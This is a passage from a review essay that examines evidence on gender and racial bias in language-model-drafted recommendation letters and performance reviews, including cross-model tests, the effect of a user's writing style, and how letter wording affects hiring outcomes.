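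These were pronoun choices by older or smaller models, so the sizes of the shifts don't carry over to letters. The GPT-5 letters should also be less exposed to this problem, because each chat contained one ordinary request about one applicant and nothing to suggest a comparison between men and women.

Hossain and colleagues tested career plans, which are closer to letters. They had a model write plans under a neutral prompt and a deliberately biased one, and counted how often the suggested job matched the stereotype for the person's gender. The share roughly doubled, from 35.1% under the neutral prompt to 74.0% under the biased one. The researchers describe matching jobs as "over five times more likely" under the biased prompt, but that figure, 5.26, is the ratio of the odds, not of the shares.

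The biased prompt also affected women more than men. It led the model to suggest a female-stereotyped job for 93.5% of the women and a male-stereotyped job for 54.5% of the men, with neutral jobs for the rest. Under the neutral prompt, the model tended towards male-stereotyped jobs for everyone, so the 35.1% doesn't show that it still treated men and women differently. If a model suggested a male-stereotyped job to 70% of both groups and a neutral job to the rest, 35% of all suggestions would match the stereotype even though gender had made no difference.

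The user's writing style may also affect the results. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts written in styles more typical of women and of men, and reports that the women's style leads to shorter, less formal and less sophisticated responses. Paired prompts can't detect this effect because they keep the user's style constant. The effect could still create a gap between male and female candidates if female supervisors write a larger share of the letters for women, as they did in Madera and colleagues' 2009 archive.

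This indirect effect is probably small. If drafts for female supervisors were 20 words shorter, the 13-percentage-point difference in that archive would make women's letters only 2.6 words shorter on average. The effect on a particular supervisor's letters could be larger, but it would apply to both male and female candidates.

### Differences between models

A result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models that nine companies released between April 2025 and June 2026. They gave each model short phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman action figure, and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Each model received 20 masculine and 20 feminine phrases, ten times each. As a control, three phrases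 in each set stated the writer's gender.

The table gives the rate at which seven of the models went against the stereotype, counting a non-binary writer as half.

| Model | Masculine phrases given to a girl | Feminine phrases given to a boy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 39.1% | 15.8% | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5% | 6.5% | 0.034 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.0% | 11.5% | 0.956 |
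| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 9.8% | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3.8% | 31.5% | 0.008 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 31.1% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.008 |

The other three models, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and Microsoft Copilot, showed no significant difference.

Bolzoni and Capraro found a significant asymmetry in five models, two in one direction and three in the other. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for ten tests, the asymmetry in Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer significant, since its p-value of 0.034 is above its threshold of 0.025. It is also not significant in the researchers' own check, which excludes the control phrases. The other four asymmetries remain significant after the correction, and the one in Mistral Small 4 is still in the opposite direction from the other three. Unlike the scattered differences in GPT-5's letters, this disagreement between models is hard to attribute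 to chance.

Results can also change from one model generation to the next. In a 2024 study, Fulgu and Capraro used the same phrases and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o attributed masculine phrases to female writers far more often than feminine phrases to male writers. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 does not show this asymmetry on this task.

But the second experiment makes it hard to call GPT-5.5 unbiased. Bolzoni and Capraro asked the models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating for abuse was 1.04 when the victim was a woman and 6.10 when the victim was a man. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot gave the lowest rating every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash gave the highest every time. None of the models rated harm to a woman as more acceptable than harm to a man.

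Neither experiment involved letters. Guessing a child's gender from a toy is roughly the reverse of describing an adult whose gender the prompt states, and a nuclear dilemma resembles letter writing even less. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. GPT-5.5 showed no asymmetry on the toy phrases but had one of the largest gaps on the dilemmas, so its letters may or may not show a gender gap.

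In contrast, Pikuliak reports that 12 models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, behaved very similarly in early 2025. This conflicts less with Bolzoni and Capraro than it seems to, because Pikuliak compared the models' scores across all 14 tests, which correlate strongly if most models do badly on creative writing and well on hiring decisions. Two models can share that pattern but go in opposite directions on a single test. The models are also from different periods, so some of the disagreement may be recent.

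One of Pikuliak's tests has models write reference letters, employee reviews and motivational letters about people with male or female names, then compares the use of stereotypically male and female words. Its score combines all three kinds of document, even though applicants write motivational letters about themselves. The test also stops each text after 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which would cut off the end of a typical letter from GPT-5. The combined score therefore can't show how any of the 12 models writes a full letter for somebody else.

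Among newer studies, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* compares German résumés from several families of models and finds no broad gender difference in length, agentic words or communal words. This extends the null results beyond GPT-5 and English. But résumés consist mostly of jobs and qualifications, and leave less room than letters for comments on character.

GPT-5 is the most recent model in the main letter experiments. The others, versions of GPT-3.5, Alpaca, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, are much older. None of these experiments covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash or Qwen3.6. The gap found in 2023 and GPT-5's mostly null results may not apply to these newer models, so an employer whose staff draft letters with one of them would need to test it on letters.

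## What models write in performance reviews

Results for recommendation letters may not carry over to performance reviews, because managers have to write reviews regularly and usually have to include criticism. Reviews also affect pay and promotion. *Gender Disparity in Evaluation of Internal Medicine Clerkship Performance* notes that clinical evaluations make up the largest part of medical students' grades on hospital placements, and that those grades carry significant weight in residency recruitment.

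Managers often draft reviews from notes, so a model has to decide which notes to use and how to interpret them. Suppose the notes say that an employee missed a deadline in March, won back a client and interrupted colleagues in two meetings. From the same notes, a model could advise Mark to plan his time better and warn Anna that she comes across as abrasive. Both criticisms have some basis in the notes, and the two drafts could contain equal numbers of agentic and communal words. But Anna, unlike Mark, would not learn what to change in her work, only that her manager dislikes her manner. A good test would therefore look at which faults a draft names and whether they concern the work or the person.

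A limited search of preprint and medical databases found no peer-reviewed experiment that did this with workplace reviews, and none on model-written clinical evaluations. The available evidence covers ChatGPT's feedback on imaginary employees, model-written reviews of university teachers, and the effect of a user's writing style.

### How many managers use these tools

Surveys suggest that many managers use AI to assess their staff, but they don't show how many reviews a model drafted. In June 2025, the careers site Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers online. According to Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it to make decisions about the people who report to them. That is 61% of those surveyed, in line with the "roughly 60%" in Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the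 Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025). Only a third of the managers who used AI this way had received formal training in what the tools can do.

Axios points out that the survey doesn't show how managers use the tools. One manager might have organised data for a review and another might have asked ChatGPT whom to lay off, so the 61% can't be read as the share of managers who draft reviews with AI.

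Other surveys are no more precise. Tech Edition's *Managers increasingly turn to AI for performance reviews* (2025) describes a survey of 1,000 American professionals by the company ZeroBounce. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*, apparently covering the same survey, reports that 26% of employees suspected AI had generated their review, though their suspicions may have been wrong. HubSpot's *AI Performance Review Playbook*, a piece of marketing, reports that 35% of respondents, including employees as well as managers, say they have used AI in their review process.

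Some employers now openly allow AI in performance reviews. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase lets its managers use AI to help write reviews, and that AI-written reviews already exist elsewhere whether or not employers approve. Dellarocas writes in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (2026) that many managers use AI to polish their reviews. Polishing gives a model less room for bias than drafting does, because the manager has already chosen which faults to mention.

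### ChatGPT's feedback on imaginary employees

The most direct evidence on workplace reviews is Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023), a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed. Textio first asked ChatGPT to write feedback for employees such as "a bubbly receptionist" or "an unusually strong construction worker", without stating their gender, and recorded which pronouns ChatGPT used.

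Occupation strongly affected which gender ChatGPT assumed in its feedback. It always wrote "she" for a kindergarten teacher, whatever trait the prompt mentioned, and treated nurses as women nine times out of ten. Traits had a weaker effect. For a "confident" employee, the feedback was gender-neutral 60% of the time, described a man 30% of the time and described a woman 10% of the time. For an "ambitious" employee, the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%.

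Textio does not give the number of runs behind these percentages, so it is unclear how easily chance could explain the result for "confident". Ten runs would mean three male answers and one female. If both were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. With 100 runs, the split would be 30 to 10, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about once in 500 tries.

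Even a reliable difference here would be weak evidence of bias in real reviews, since a manager knows the employee's gender and would correct a wrong pronoun. ChatGPT was given a trait and chose a gender to go with it, and a model that imagines confident people as men might still describe a particular man and woman as equally confident. Textio argues that the results match its data on human-written reviews, in which managers more often describe men as confident and ambitious, but those managers were choosing traits for people they knew.

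Textio's second test is closer to what managers do. It used 150 prompts, some of which asked for a review of "an engineer who collaborates well with his teammates". The versions differed only in the pronoun ("his", "her" or "their") and did not include names. For more than 80% of the prompts, ChatGPT gave substantially the same feedback regardless of gender. But feedback for women was about 15% longer, and most of the additional words were criticism.

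The blog post doesn't explain how these two findings fit together. If four fifths of the reviews were the same length for men and women, an average difference of 15% would require the rest to be about 75% longer for women. Alternatively, most reviews of women may have contained slightly more criticism, but not enough for Textio to count it as a substantial change. An employer would want to know which, because a problem confined to a few unusual prompts would affect far fewer people.

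Textio illustrates the difference with an engineer "who stops at nothing to hit his goals". ChatGPT wrote entirely positive feedback for him, but longer and more critical feedback for a woman with the same description. Textio says such contrasts were "not too common". The phrase "stops at nothing" can also suggest ruthlessness, so ChatGPT may have treated the same trait more harshly in a woman. A single example can't establish this.

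Longer feedback isn't always worse for the employee. *Assessment of Gender-Based Linguistic Differences in Physician Trainee Evaluations of Medical Faculty* found that comments people wrote about female faculty were also slightly longer, with a median of 33 words compared with 30 for men, yet women and men received practically the same numerical ratings. Specific criticism can also help someone improve. But Textio's short prompts described no mistakes, so the model probably hallucinated the specific faults in its feedback, and a manager who left them in would be criticising an employee for something nobody had observed.

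The post reports no significance tests, and Textio had a commercial interest in the results. Textio's *I wrote thousands of documents with ChatGPT* mentions that the company had recently launched a performance management product. The post on feedback concludes that good feedback needs specialised data and invites readers to try Textio's tool. However, Textio also reported that most of the feedback was the same for men and women, which a company that wanted only to alarm employers would be unlikely to report.

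Textio's co-founder Kieran Snyder later tested how the faults ChatGPT invents vary by race, rather than gender. GeekWire reports that she asked for sample feedback on a digital marketer who had a tough first year, and changed only whether the marketer had attended Harvard or Howard, a historically Black university. Over hundreds of queries, the feedback for Harvard graduates tended to be that they should lead more, while the feedback for Howard graduates tended to be that they lacked technical skills or attention to detail.

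Snyder described the result on a podcast, and GeekWire gives no counts. The two universities also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole difference. The design is still useful for studying gender. Counts of agentic and communal words could easily miss the contrast between "lead more" and "check your work", though the second criticism does more harm to someone's reputation for competence.

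### Reviews of university teachers

The largest peer-reviewed test of model-written reviews is part of a benchmark by Wan and Chang that also covers letters. Each prompt describes the person to be reviewed, for example "Keisha, a Black female professor in the Chemistry department". The benchmark combines 40 names with 15 departments for a total of 600 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

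All three models used a smaller share of agentic sentences for women than for men. The gap was 3.3 percentage points for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 4.1 for Mistral 7B and 5.8 for Llama 3 8B. In a ten-sentence review, that is a difference of between a third and just over half of a sentence.

| Share of agentic sentences | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 36.0% | 47.9% | 44.3% |
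| White women | 33.2% | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| Black men | 32.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% |
| Black women | 30.7% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Hispanic men | 38.5% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| Hispanic women | 33.2% | 35.6% | 35.5% |
| Asian men | 37.8% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Asian women | 34.0% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

Within every racial group, each model wrote less agentic reviews for women than for men. Race mattered at least as much as gender. The gap between white and Black professors was 3.3 points for ChatGPT, 6.2 for Mistral and 9.9 for Llama 3. White men came first in the letters but not always in the reviews. ChatGPT's most agentic reviews were for Hispanic men and Llama 3's were for Asian men.

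Wan and Chang report no significance tests. If the reviews varied by about 16 points, as the career plans did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, chance would be very unlikely to explain the overall gender gaps, which compare 900 reviews of men with 900 of women. Each percentage in the table comes from only 225 reviews, so differences of less than about three points could easily be chance. That includes ChatGPT's gap of 1.2 points between Black men and Black women, but not Llama 3's gap of 11.1 points between Asian men and women.

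The models' gaps are all wider than the 0.9 points that Wan and Chang found in student reviews from the website RateMyProfessor. But the human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 447 reviews of women and 2,069 of men. Men's reviews were 22 points more agentic in accounting, and women's were 10 points more agentic in fine arts, but those fields had only 20 and 35 reviews of women, so much of the variation may be chance. If individual reviews varied by 30 points, which is plausible for short comments, the true human gap could be between about 2 points in women's favour and 4 in men's, a range that includes ChatGPT's gap.

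The classifier also labelled about 78% of sentences in the human reviews as agentic, compared with 33% to 44% in the models' reviews. Models may write much warmer reviews than students do, but the classifier may also have misread the students' comments, since it has no neutral label for a remark like "his exams are hard". Either way, the two sets of reviews differ so much that comparing their gender gaps provides only weak evidence that models are more biased than students.

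In an unreviewed thesis, *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Huang (2024) tested GPT-4 on a similar task. The model wrote 360 short evaluations "from a student perspective" of Mary Woods or John Woods, 30 for each name in each of six subjects. Huang then identified the ten adjectives most typical of each gender in each subject. Words about support and approachability were more typical of Mary, while words such as "interesting" and "intriguing" were more typical of John. Words of high praise, such as "outstanding", were about equally common among the adjectives for both.

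Huang interprets this as the familiar contrast between communal women and agentic men. The engineering evaluations give some support to the communal half, since "available" described Mary as approachable 12 times and John only twice. Evidence for the agentic half is weaker, because an interesting lecturer isn't necessarily a leader or a high achiever. Huang's other main example, "admirable", appeared six times for John and once for Mary, which could easily be chance.

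The adjectives for Mary were also more positive on average (p = 0.038). That test appears to compare six subject averages for Mary with six for John, using only their most distinctive adjectives, so it doesn't show that whole evaluations were more favourable to her. Huang also concludes that women received negative comments more often, but the only evidence is one negative sentence, a request for learning materials "a bit earlier", among the 23 that contained "admirable" or "available".

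Student reviews are an imperfect substitute for a manager's review. Helping students is part of a teacher's job, so "available" is relevant praise for a professor but might not be for an accountant. Students also review someone with authority over them, while a manager compares an employee's work with agreed goals and may have to justify the rating. Neither study gave the models any record of the teacher's work. The studies also didn't count the kinds of fault the models named, so an employer can't learn from them whether a draft review of a woman would criticize her personality more than a man's would.

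*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) notes that gender bias in feedback to students can affect how far the feedback supports their autonomy and what it assumes about their competence. Studies of performance reviews could measure the same things. For example, a model might advise a man to take more initiative and a woman to check with her manager more often.

### The style of the person asking

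The drafts may also depend on who asks for them. *It's How You Ask*, published in August 2026, tested this with 427 real requests to chatbots: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used more features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other was more direct, which they associate with men. The researchers then compared the responses of GPT-4 and three smaller models, all old by the time of publication.

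Style differed most consistently in formality, which the study scores by comparing noun-like with verb-like constructions. GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for requests in the women's style and 63.1 for requests in the men's. Its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7, a difference with an effect size of roughly 0.3, judging by the p-value. The requests differed by 15 points, so most of the difference in formality did not carry over to the responses.

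Other differences were small or absent. In a second round of GPT-4 responses, the job applications averaged 284 words for both styles, and those for the men's style were about 0.4 of a school grade harder to read. Politeness and "clout" did not differ significantly. The clout measure in this study compares confident with tentative words, so it avoids the LIWC score's problem with pronouns. Signing off with a man's or a woman's name made no significant difference to any measure.

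These results probably overstate what most women would experience, because few managers write like the requests in the women's style. Human raters scored the realism of those requests at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. The rewritten emails in the women's style contained about nine hedges each, and one rewritten request asked the model to "sort of polish up" a letter, followed by "don't you think?"

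Some of the gap in formality may also come from text outside the draft. *It's How You Ask* gives an example in which the reply to a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" opened with "I'd be happy to help", while the reply to the direct request contained only the email. If such openings were common, they would make the whole response less formal, but a manager would delete them before sending the draft.

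If a manager who writes tentatively gets slightly plainer drafts, the difference could matter when a promotion committee compares that manager's team members with employees from other teams. However, the study did not test reviews or how readers respond to them.

The effect could be more personal in self-reviews, where the employee both writes the request and is the person described. Job applications are the closest task in the study. In a preliminary check, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters. It judged the writer more competent in the men's style in 25 pairs and in the women's style in 11, and found no difference in 67. The researchers consider the check incomplete, and GPT-4's opinion may not match a manager's.

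A model may also apply stereotypes when it writes in the first person. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports consistent gender bias in job interview answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, across question types and jobs. Writing a self-review is a similar task, but it should draw on a real year's work, so the model has less to invent.

What employees tell the model about their year's work may matter more than how formally they write. "I think I helped with the launch" is more tentative than "I led the launch", but it also claims less. A model that sticks to the request will repeat the smaller claim, even if the employees who wrote these two sentences did the same work. *It's How You Ask* can't measure this effect because its rewrites were meant to keep the content of each request the same.

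## Whether the wording changes who is hired or promoted

The claim that AI drafts keep women from getting jobs depends on three others: readers give lower ratings when a letter is more communal (calling a woman "warm", for example) or less agentic, those ratings change decisions, and model-written drafts for women and men differ enough to have this effect. Most studies test only one of these claims. One experiment comes close to testing all three together, and it found a much larger effect than the separate studies would suggest.

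### How professors rated communal letters

In the second part of Madera and colleagues' 2009 study, *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia*, six psychology professors rated letters from the study's archive. Each professor rated 100 letters that none of the others read and 25 that all six read, as if the applicant were seeking a tenure-track post in a psychology department. The researchers had removed names and replaced pronouns with forms like "he/she", so the professors could respond only to the letters' content.

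Letters with more communal wording were rated lower for hireability (β = −0.28), while agentic wording made no significant difference (β = 0.09). The researchers suggest that the professors may have expected agency from every applicant, or may have paid more attention to the publications that some letters mentioned. The study supports the critics' concern about warm words more than their concern about missing leadership words.

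After adjusting for wording, the applicant's gender did not predict the ratings either (β = 0.04), but this doesn't show whether women's letters scored lower overall. A second analysis traced the path from gender to wording to rating. Women's letters were more communal (β = −0.28, with women coded 1 and men 2), and communal letters scored lower (β = −0.26). Multiplying these coefficients gives 0.07, and dividing by the 0.50 standard deviation of the gender variable gives a small gap in ratings between men and women, about 0.15 standard deviations.

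The researchers did not alter the letters, so something other than the wording may explain why the communal ones were rated lower. A supervisor with little to say about a student's research may write about her kindness to undergraduates instead, and a professor who rates that letter low may be reacting to the missing research. The analysis adjusted for publications and honours, but not for the quality of the work. Also, half of the communal score came from a list of words about other people, such as "colleagues" and "they", so the study can't show how readers respond to "caring" or "warm" alone.

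The professors in *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* only rated applicants for an imagined post, although the abstract refers to "hiring decisions". The study has no record of who was hired, and the researchers urge caution about applying the result to women's careers. Wan and colleagues cite the study in connection with medical residencies, but none of the applicants sought one. Stark (2010) had already gone beyond the result in a news article about the research, writing that the differences may be keeping women from jobs and promotions "in academia and medicine".

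### One doubtful sentence

The 2019 study *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* provides better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only one sentence in the letter. They recruited 305 professors at American universities, 43% of them psychologists, by emailing academics they could reach and asking them to pass the study on. Each professor read a one-page letter for a man or a woman applying for a junior post at a research university, then rated the applicant's research and teaching from 1 to 7.

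| Sentence about the applicant | Research rating, all | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: will be "a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Irrelevant: enjoys skiing and photography | 3.96 | 3.78 | 4.12 |
| Faint praise: will become "better than average" | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.34 |
| Hedging: the writer is "uncertain" of top potential | 3.43 | 3.15 | 3.67 |
| Negative: lacks the skills to be the best | 2.89 | 2.56 | 3.21 |

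The negative sentence lowered the research rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for one sentence. The paper reports that hedging also lowered ratings significantly, but the published averages give little support for this. A simple t-test of the 0.35-point difference between the hedged letter and the control gives a p-value of about 0.12. The hedged letter also scored only 0.09 points below the letter with faint praise, and the paper treats faint praise as having no significant effect. The control sentence used the word "solid", which is lukewarm praise for a researcher, and a more enthusiastic control might have produced larger differences.

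Readers did not penalize women more than men for the same doubt. The negative sentence lowered men's ratings by 1.25 points and women's by 0.55, though the study found no significant difference in how the sentences affected men and women. Any disadvantage for women would have to come from how often writers express doubt about them. In the archive, 14% of women's letters and 10% of men's contained a negative statement, while 20% and 15% contained a hedge. If each negative statement lowers a rating by 0.89 points and each hedge by 0.35, the average woman's rating drops about 0.05 points more than the average man's. Nearly all of that difference falls on the few women whose letters contain the extra doubts, and it could easily decide whether they get an interview.

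AI drafts probably don't harm women by expressing extra doubt about them, since ChatGPT's letters in 2023 were almost uniformly positive and showed no sign of such doubt. A supervisor who starts from an AI draft may even express fewer doubts than one who writes from scratch.

Unlike recommendation letters, performance reviews normally include criticism. In the 2019 experiment, doubts about an applicant's research did not significantly change the ratings of their teaching. If managers read reviews the same way, calling Anna abrasive would damage only her reputation as a colleague, and telling Mark to plan his time better would damage only his reputation for organisation. Which criticism was more harmful would depend on what the next job requires.

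### Hiring managers and model-written letters

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) had real hiring managers judge applications that contained model-written letters. They randomly assigned male or female names to invented résumés and had a language model write a recommendation letter from each résumé. The letters for men and women differed markedly in wording, as they had in Wan and colleagues' study. The economists then put together three sets of applications.

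| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

The managers estimated how likely they would be to hire each applicant and at what wage, and the experiment gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. With these three sets, the overall gap between men and women splits into two parts:

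total gap (A − C) = response to the name (A − B) + response to the letter (B − C)

Managers were substantially more likely to hire the applicants in set A than those in set C, and assigned them a 21% higher wage. When the letters were the same, as in sets A and B, the gaps in hiring and pay were no longer statistically significant. Bohren and colleagues conclude that the letters account for essentially all of the discrimination. An insignificant gap isn't necessarily zero, but the letters clearly account for most of the discrimination.

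This could help explain why a 2023 meta-analysis, cited by Bohren and colleagues, found little sign of discrimination in recent years in experiments that sent employers matching applications under male and female names. Such experiments give both applicants the same documents, so they can't detect unfairness in how those documents are usually written. An employer who judges every letter by the same standard will still favour men if the letters describe men more favourably.

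Critics of AI drafting have no stronger evidence than this experiment, but it leaves two questions open. It had no fourth set pairing a man's application with a letter written for a woman, so we can't tell whether the women's letters would have hurt any applicant or whether managers held the wording against women in particular. The letters in sets B and C may also have differed in more than communal wording, such as in length, technical detail or invented achievements. The managers may have reacted to any of these differences, so we can't conclude that communal words caused the result.

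The setting may also have increased the effect. The managers had a résumé and a letter, while most employers also interview people before setting a wage. *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), the version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, presents the result as evidence about hiring in science and technology, where readers may value warmth less than they would in a nurse or a teacher. The letters also came from a model available by 2024, and Mao and colleagues say it remains unclear how much the small differences they found in letters from the newer GPT-5 matter to reviewers.

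### Letters and real careers

Two large studies of economists compare recommendation letters with the jobs the candidates later got. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,366 letters for 2,227 new PhDs who had applied to an American policy institution. They searched for the applicants' names in the staff lists of top-20 departments and in the bylines of journal articles.

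Applicants with longer letters, or with a letter that recommended them to a "top" department, were more likely to start their careers in a top department. They also published more in top journals within three years. Applicants whose letters had a larger share of standout words tended to have more of these publications, and those whose letters had a larger share of grindstone words tended to have fewer. Women's letters were 8% to 15% less likely to contain a "top" recommendation, largely because women more often had female letter writers, who gave fewer such recommendations regardless of the applicant's gender.

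The results for publications suggest caution, because journal editors don't read recommendation letters. A letter can affect publications only indirectly, for example by helping someone into a department with more time and money for research. A simpler explanation is that supervisors recognise promising researchers and write better letters for them. This could also explain much of the link between letters and first jobs. Hirtle and Kovner adjusted for the applicant's field and university, among other things, but couldn't measure promise directly. Some outcomes were worse for women even after they adjusted for the letters, so wording explains at most part of the gap.

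Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, studied nearly 9,000 letters for 2,900 applicants to a British university. They sorted the letters by whether the final paragraph stressed ability, hard work, both or neither. Among the 1,862 candidates who found academic posts, 28% went to one of the world's top 200 institutions for economics. Women whose letters stressed neither quality were 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to go to one of these institutions. Among candidates whose letters stressed hard work, this gap was 15 points less favourable to women, so women no longer had an advantage.

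Like Hirtle and Kovner's results, these are correlations, but they suggest that the same kind of letter can be associated with different outcomes for men and women. Studies that remove the applicant's gender can't detect this difference.

How much a letter matters depends on the employer. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* cites a survey in which the heads of political science departments at 231 universities ranked letters among the three most important factors in choosing whom to interview. It also cites an experiment in which a strong letter made professors more likely to invite an applicant, and research showing that people outside universities rely on letters less. The same difference in wording could therefore matter much more for a lectureship than for an office job.

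All of this evidence concerns hiring, and none of these studies examines whether the wording of a performance review affects pay rises or promotions. University administrators use outside letters when they promote staff, so the results for letters may apply to academic promotion. Company reviews are harder to compare with these letters, because the people who decide on a promotion often know the employee and have a numerical rating as well as the text.

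### Whether strong praise backfires for women

If communal letters hurt women, adding more agentic praise may not be enough to help them, because people may also penalise women who seem too forceful. Madera and colleagues' 2009 paper reviews earlier research on this backlash, much of it by the psychologist Madeline Heilman. Stereotypes include beliefs about how women should behave as well as how they do behave, and women who violate those expectations can be penalised. Heilman and Tyler Okimoto attributed the penalty for women who succeed at "male" tasks to an "implied communality deficit", the assumption that such women must lack warmth. If they are right, a letter that praises a woman's leadership and warmth could serve her better than one that praises only her leadership.

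Heilman's related "lack of fit" model predicts that communal praise does the most harm in jobs that people see as masculine. The 2009 ratings are consistent with this, since the professors were choosing for a research university. The model predicts less harm, or perhaps a benefit, for jobs in a children's hospital or a primary school, but the 2009 study did not test other kinds of jobs.

Hochleitner and colleagues examined a similar worry about praise for ability. In one experiment, 514 academic economists each saw three versions of the closing paragraph of a letter for a candidate called either Julia or Thomas. Three sentences varied between the versions, stressing talent ("bright and creative"), hard work ("extremely hardworking") or neither. The economists chose the version most likely to make them interview the candidate. In a second experiment, American and British graduates recruited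 online hired one of three candidates of the same gender, each with a different letter, and earned more if the person they hired did well in a quiz.

| Share choosing each letter | Ability | Hard work | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists, man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Online recruiters, woman | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online recruiters, man | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

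Recruiters clearly preferred letters that praised ability for both genders, and if anything this praise helped women more. After adjustment, the economists chose the ability letter 8 percentage points more often for women than for men, and the online recruiters chose it 6 points more often, though only the online difference was significant. The economists were also significantly less likely to choose the hard-work letter for a woman. Many people who write letters don't expect the ability letter to work best. When the researchers asked another group of economists which letter would, 70.6% correctly chose the ability letter for Thomas and 65.9% did so for Julia.

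The design may exaggerate how much readers care about wording. Each economist saw all three versions side by side, which made the differences obvious, while a real committee sees one version of each letter among hundreds of others. The result is also limited evidence about backlash against assertive women. Readers may accept "bright", which praises talent, more easily in a letter for a woman than "forceful" or "dominant", two of the words on the 2009 study's agentic list. In Liu and colleagues' writing experiment, the woman whom participants described as more competent was less popular as a potential colleague, so the penalty may affect liking more than hiring.

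Recruiters in both experiments also favoured women when the letters were the same. The economists rated Julia about half a point higher than Thomas on a scale from 0 to 10, whichever letter she had. Hochleitner and colleagues then combined the recruiters' choices with the letters that other participants had picked for men and women. Women's weaker letters cancelled much of their advantage. Where the letter writers held stereotyped views or didn't know the research on gender bias, women had a net loss of about 5%. Those writers were about 14 percentage points less likely to give the ability letter to a woman than to a man, compared with a gap of 3.5 points in the archive of real letters.

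### How large an effect to expect from a draft

The harm from a draft depends on how much its wording changes with gender and on how strongly readers react:

effect on rating = gap in wording × readers' response to the wording

In the 2009 study, ratings fell by roughly 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of communal wording. The gap in communal wording between letters for women and men depends on the model. *What's in a Name?* found more communal words for women on three of its six prompts in 2023. It could reliably detect gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for those three prompts. The expected effect on ratings would then be 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11 standard deviations. In GPT-5's letters about Alex, the communal gap was 0.05 standard deviations, which gives an expected effect of 0.014 standard deviations.

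Suppose a committee judges applicants by letters alone and interviews the top 10% of men, and the women are equally good. An effect of 0.11 would lower the share of women who get interviews from 10% to 8.2%, a real loss for those near the cut-off. The GPT-5 effect would lower it to 9.8%, a change that would be almost impossible to detect. Both estimates assume that the 2009 correlation is entirely causal and that the committee has nothing else to read, so they are more likely to overstate the loss than understate it. The GPT-5 gap is also uncertain, because it comes from only 30 pairs of letters.

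Such small gaps in word counts don't easily explain a 21% difference in wages. Managers may respond to things that word lists miss, such as which achievements a letter puts first or how specific it is about technical skill. In that case, the word counts would understate the problem, and GPT-5's similar scores for men and women would be less reassuring. The letters in Bohren and colleagues' experiment may also have differed by more than most drafts do. Or the 21% estimate may be too high by chance, as striking first results often are.

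Repeating the experiment with a current model could distinguish between these explanations. It would need the missing fourth set and several drafts for each résumé, so that one unusually good or bad letter could not decide the result. Researchers could also edit the letters to change only the communal words. If managers' wage offers stayed the same after that edit, something other than the words critics blame would be causing the harm, and a tool that only swapped "warm" for "confident" would not help.

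### When a model reads the letter

Employers can also use language models to assess applications, and a model may not respond to a letter as a person does. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. They gave the models 120 real résumés under different names. Some names were typically male or female, and others were neutral but followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked each model for a rating of the candidate's qualifications, a hiring decision and a salary.

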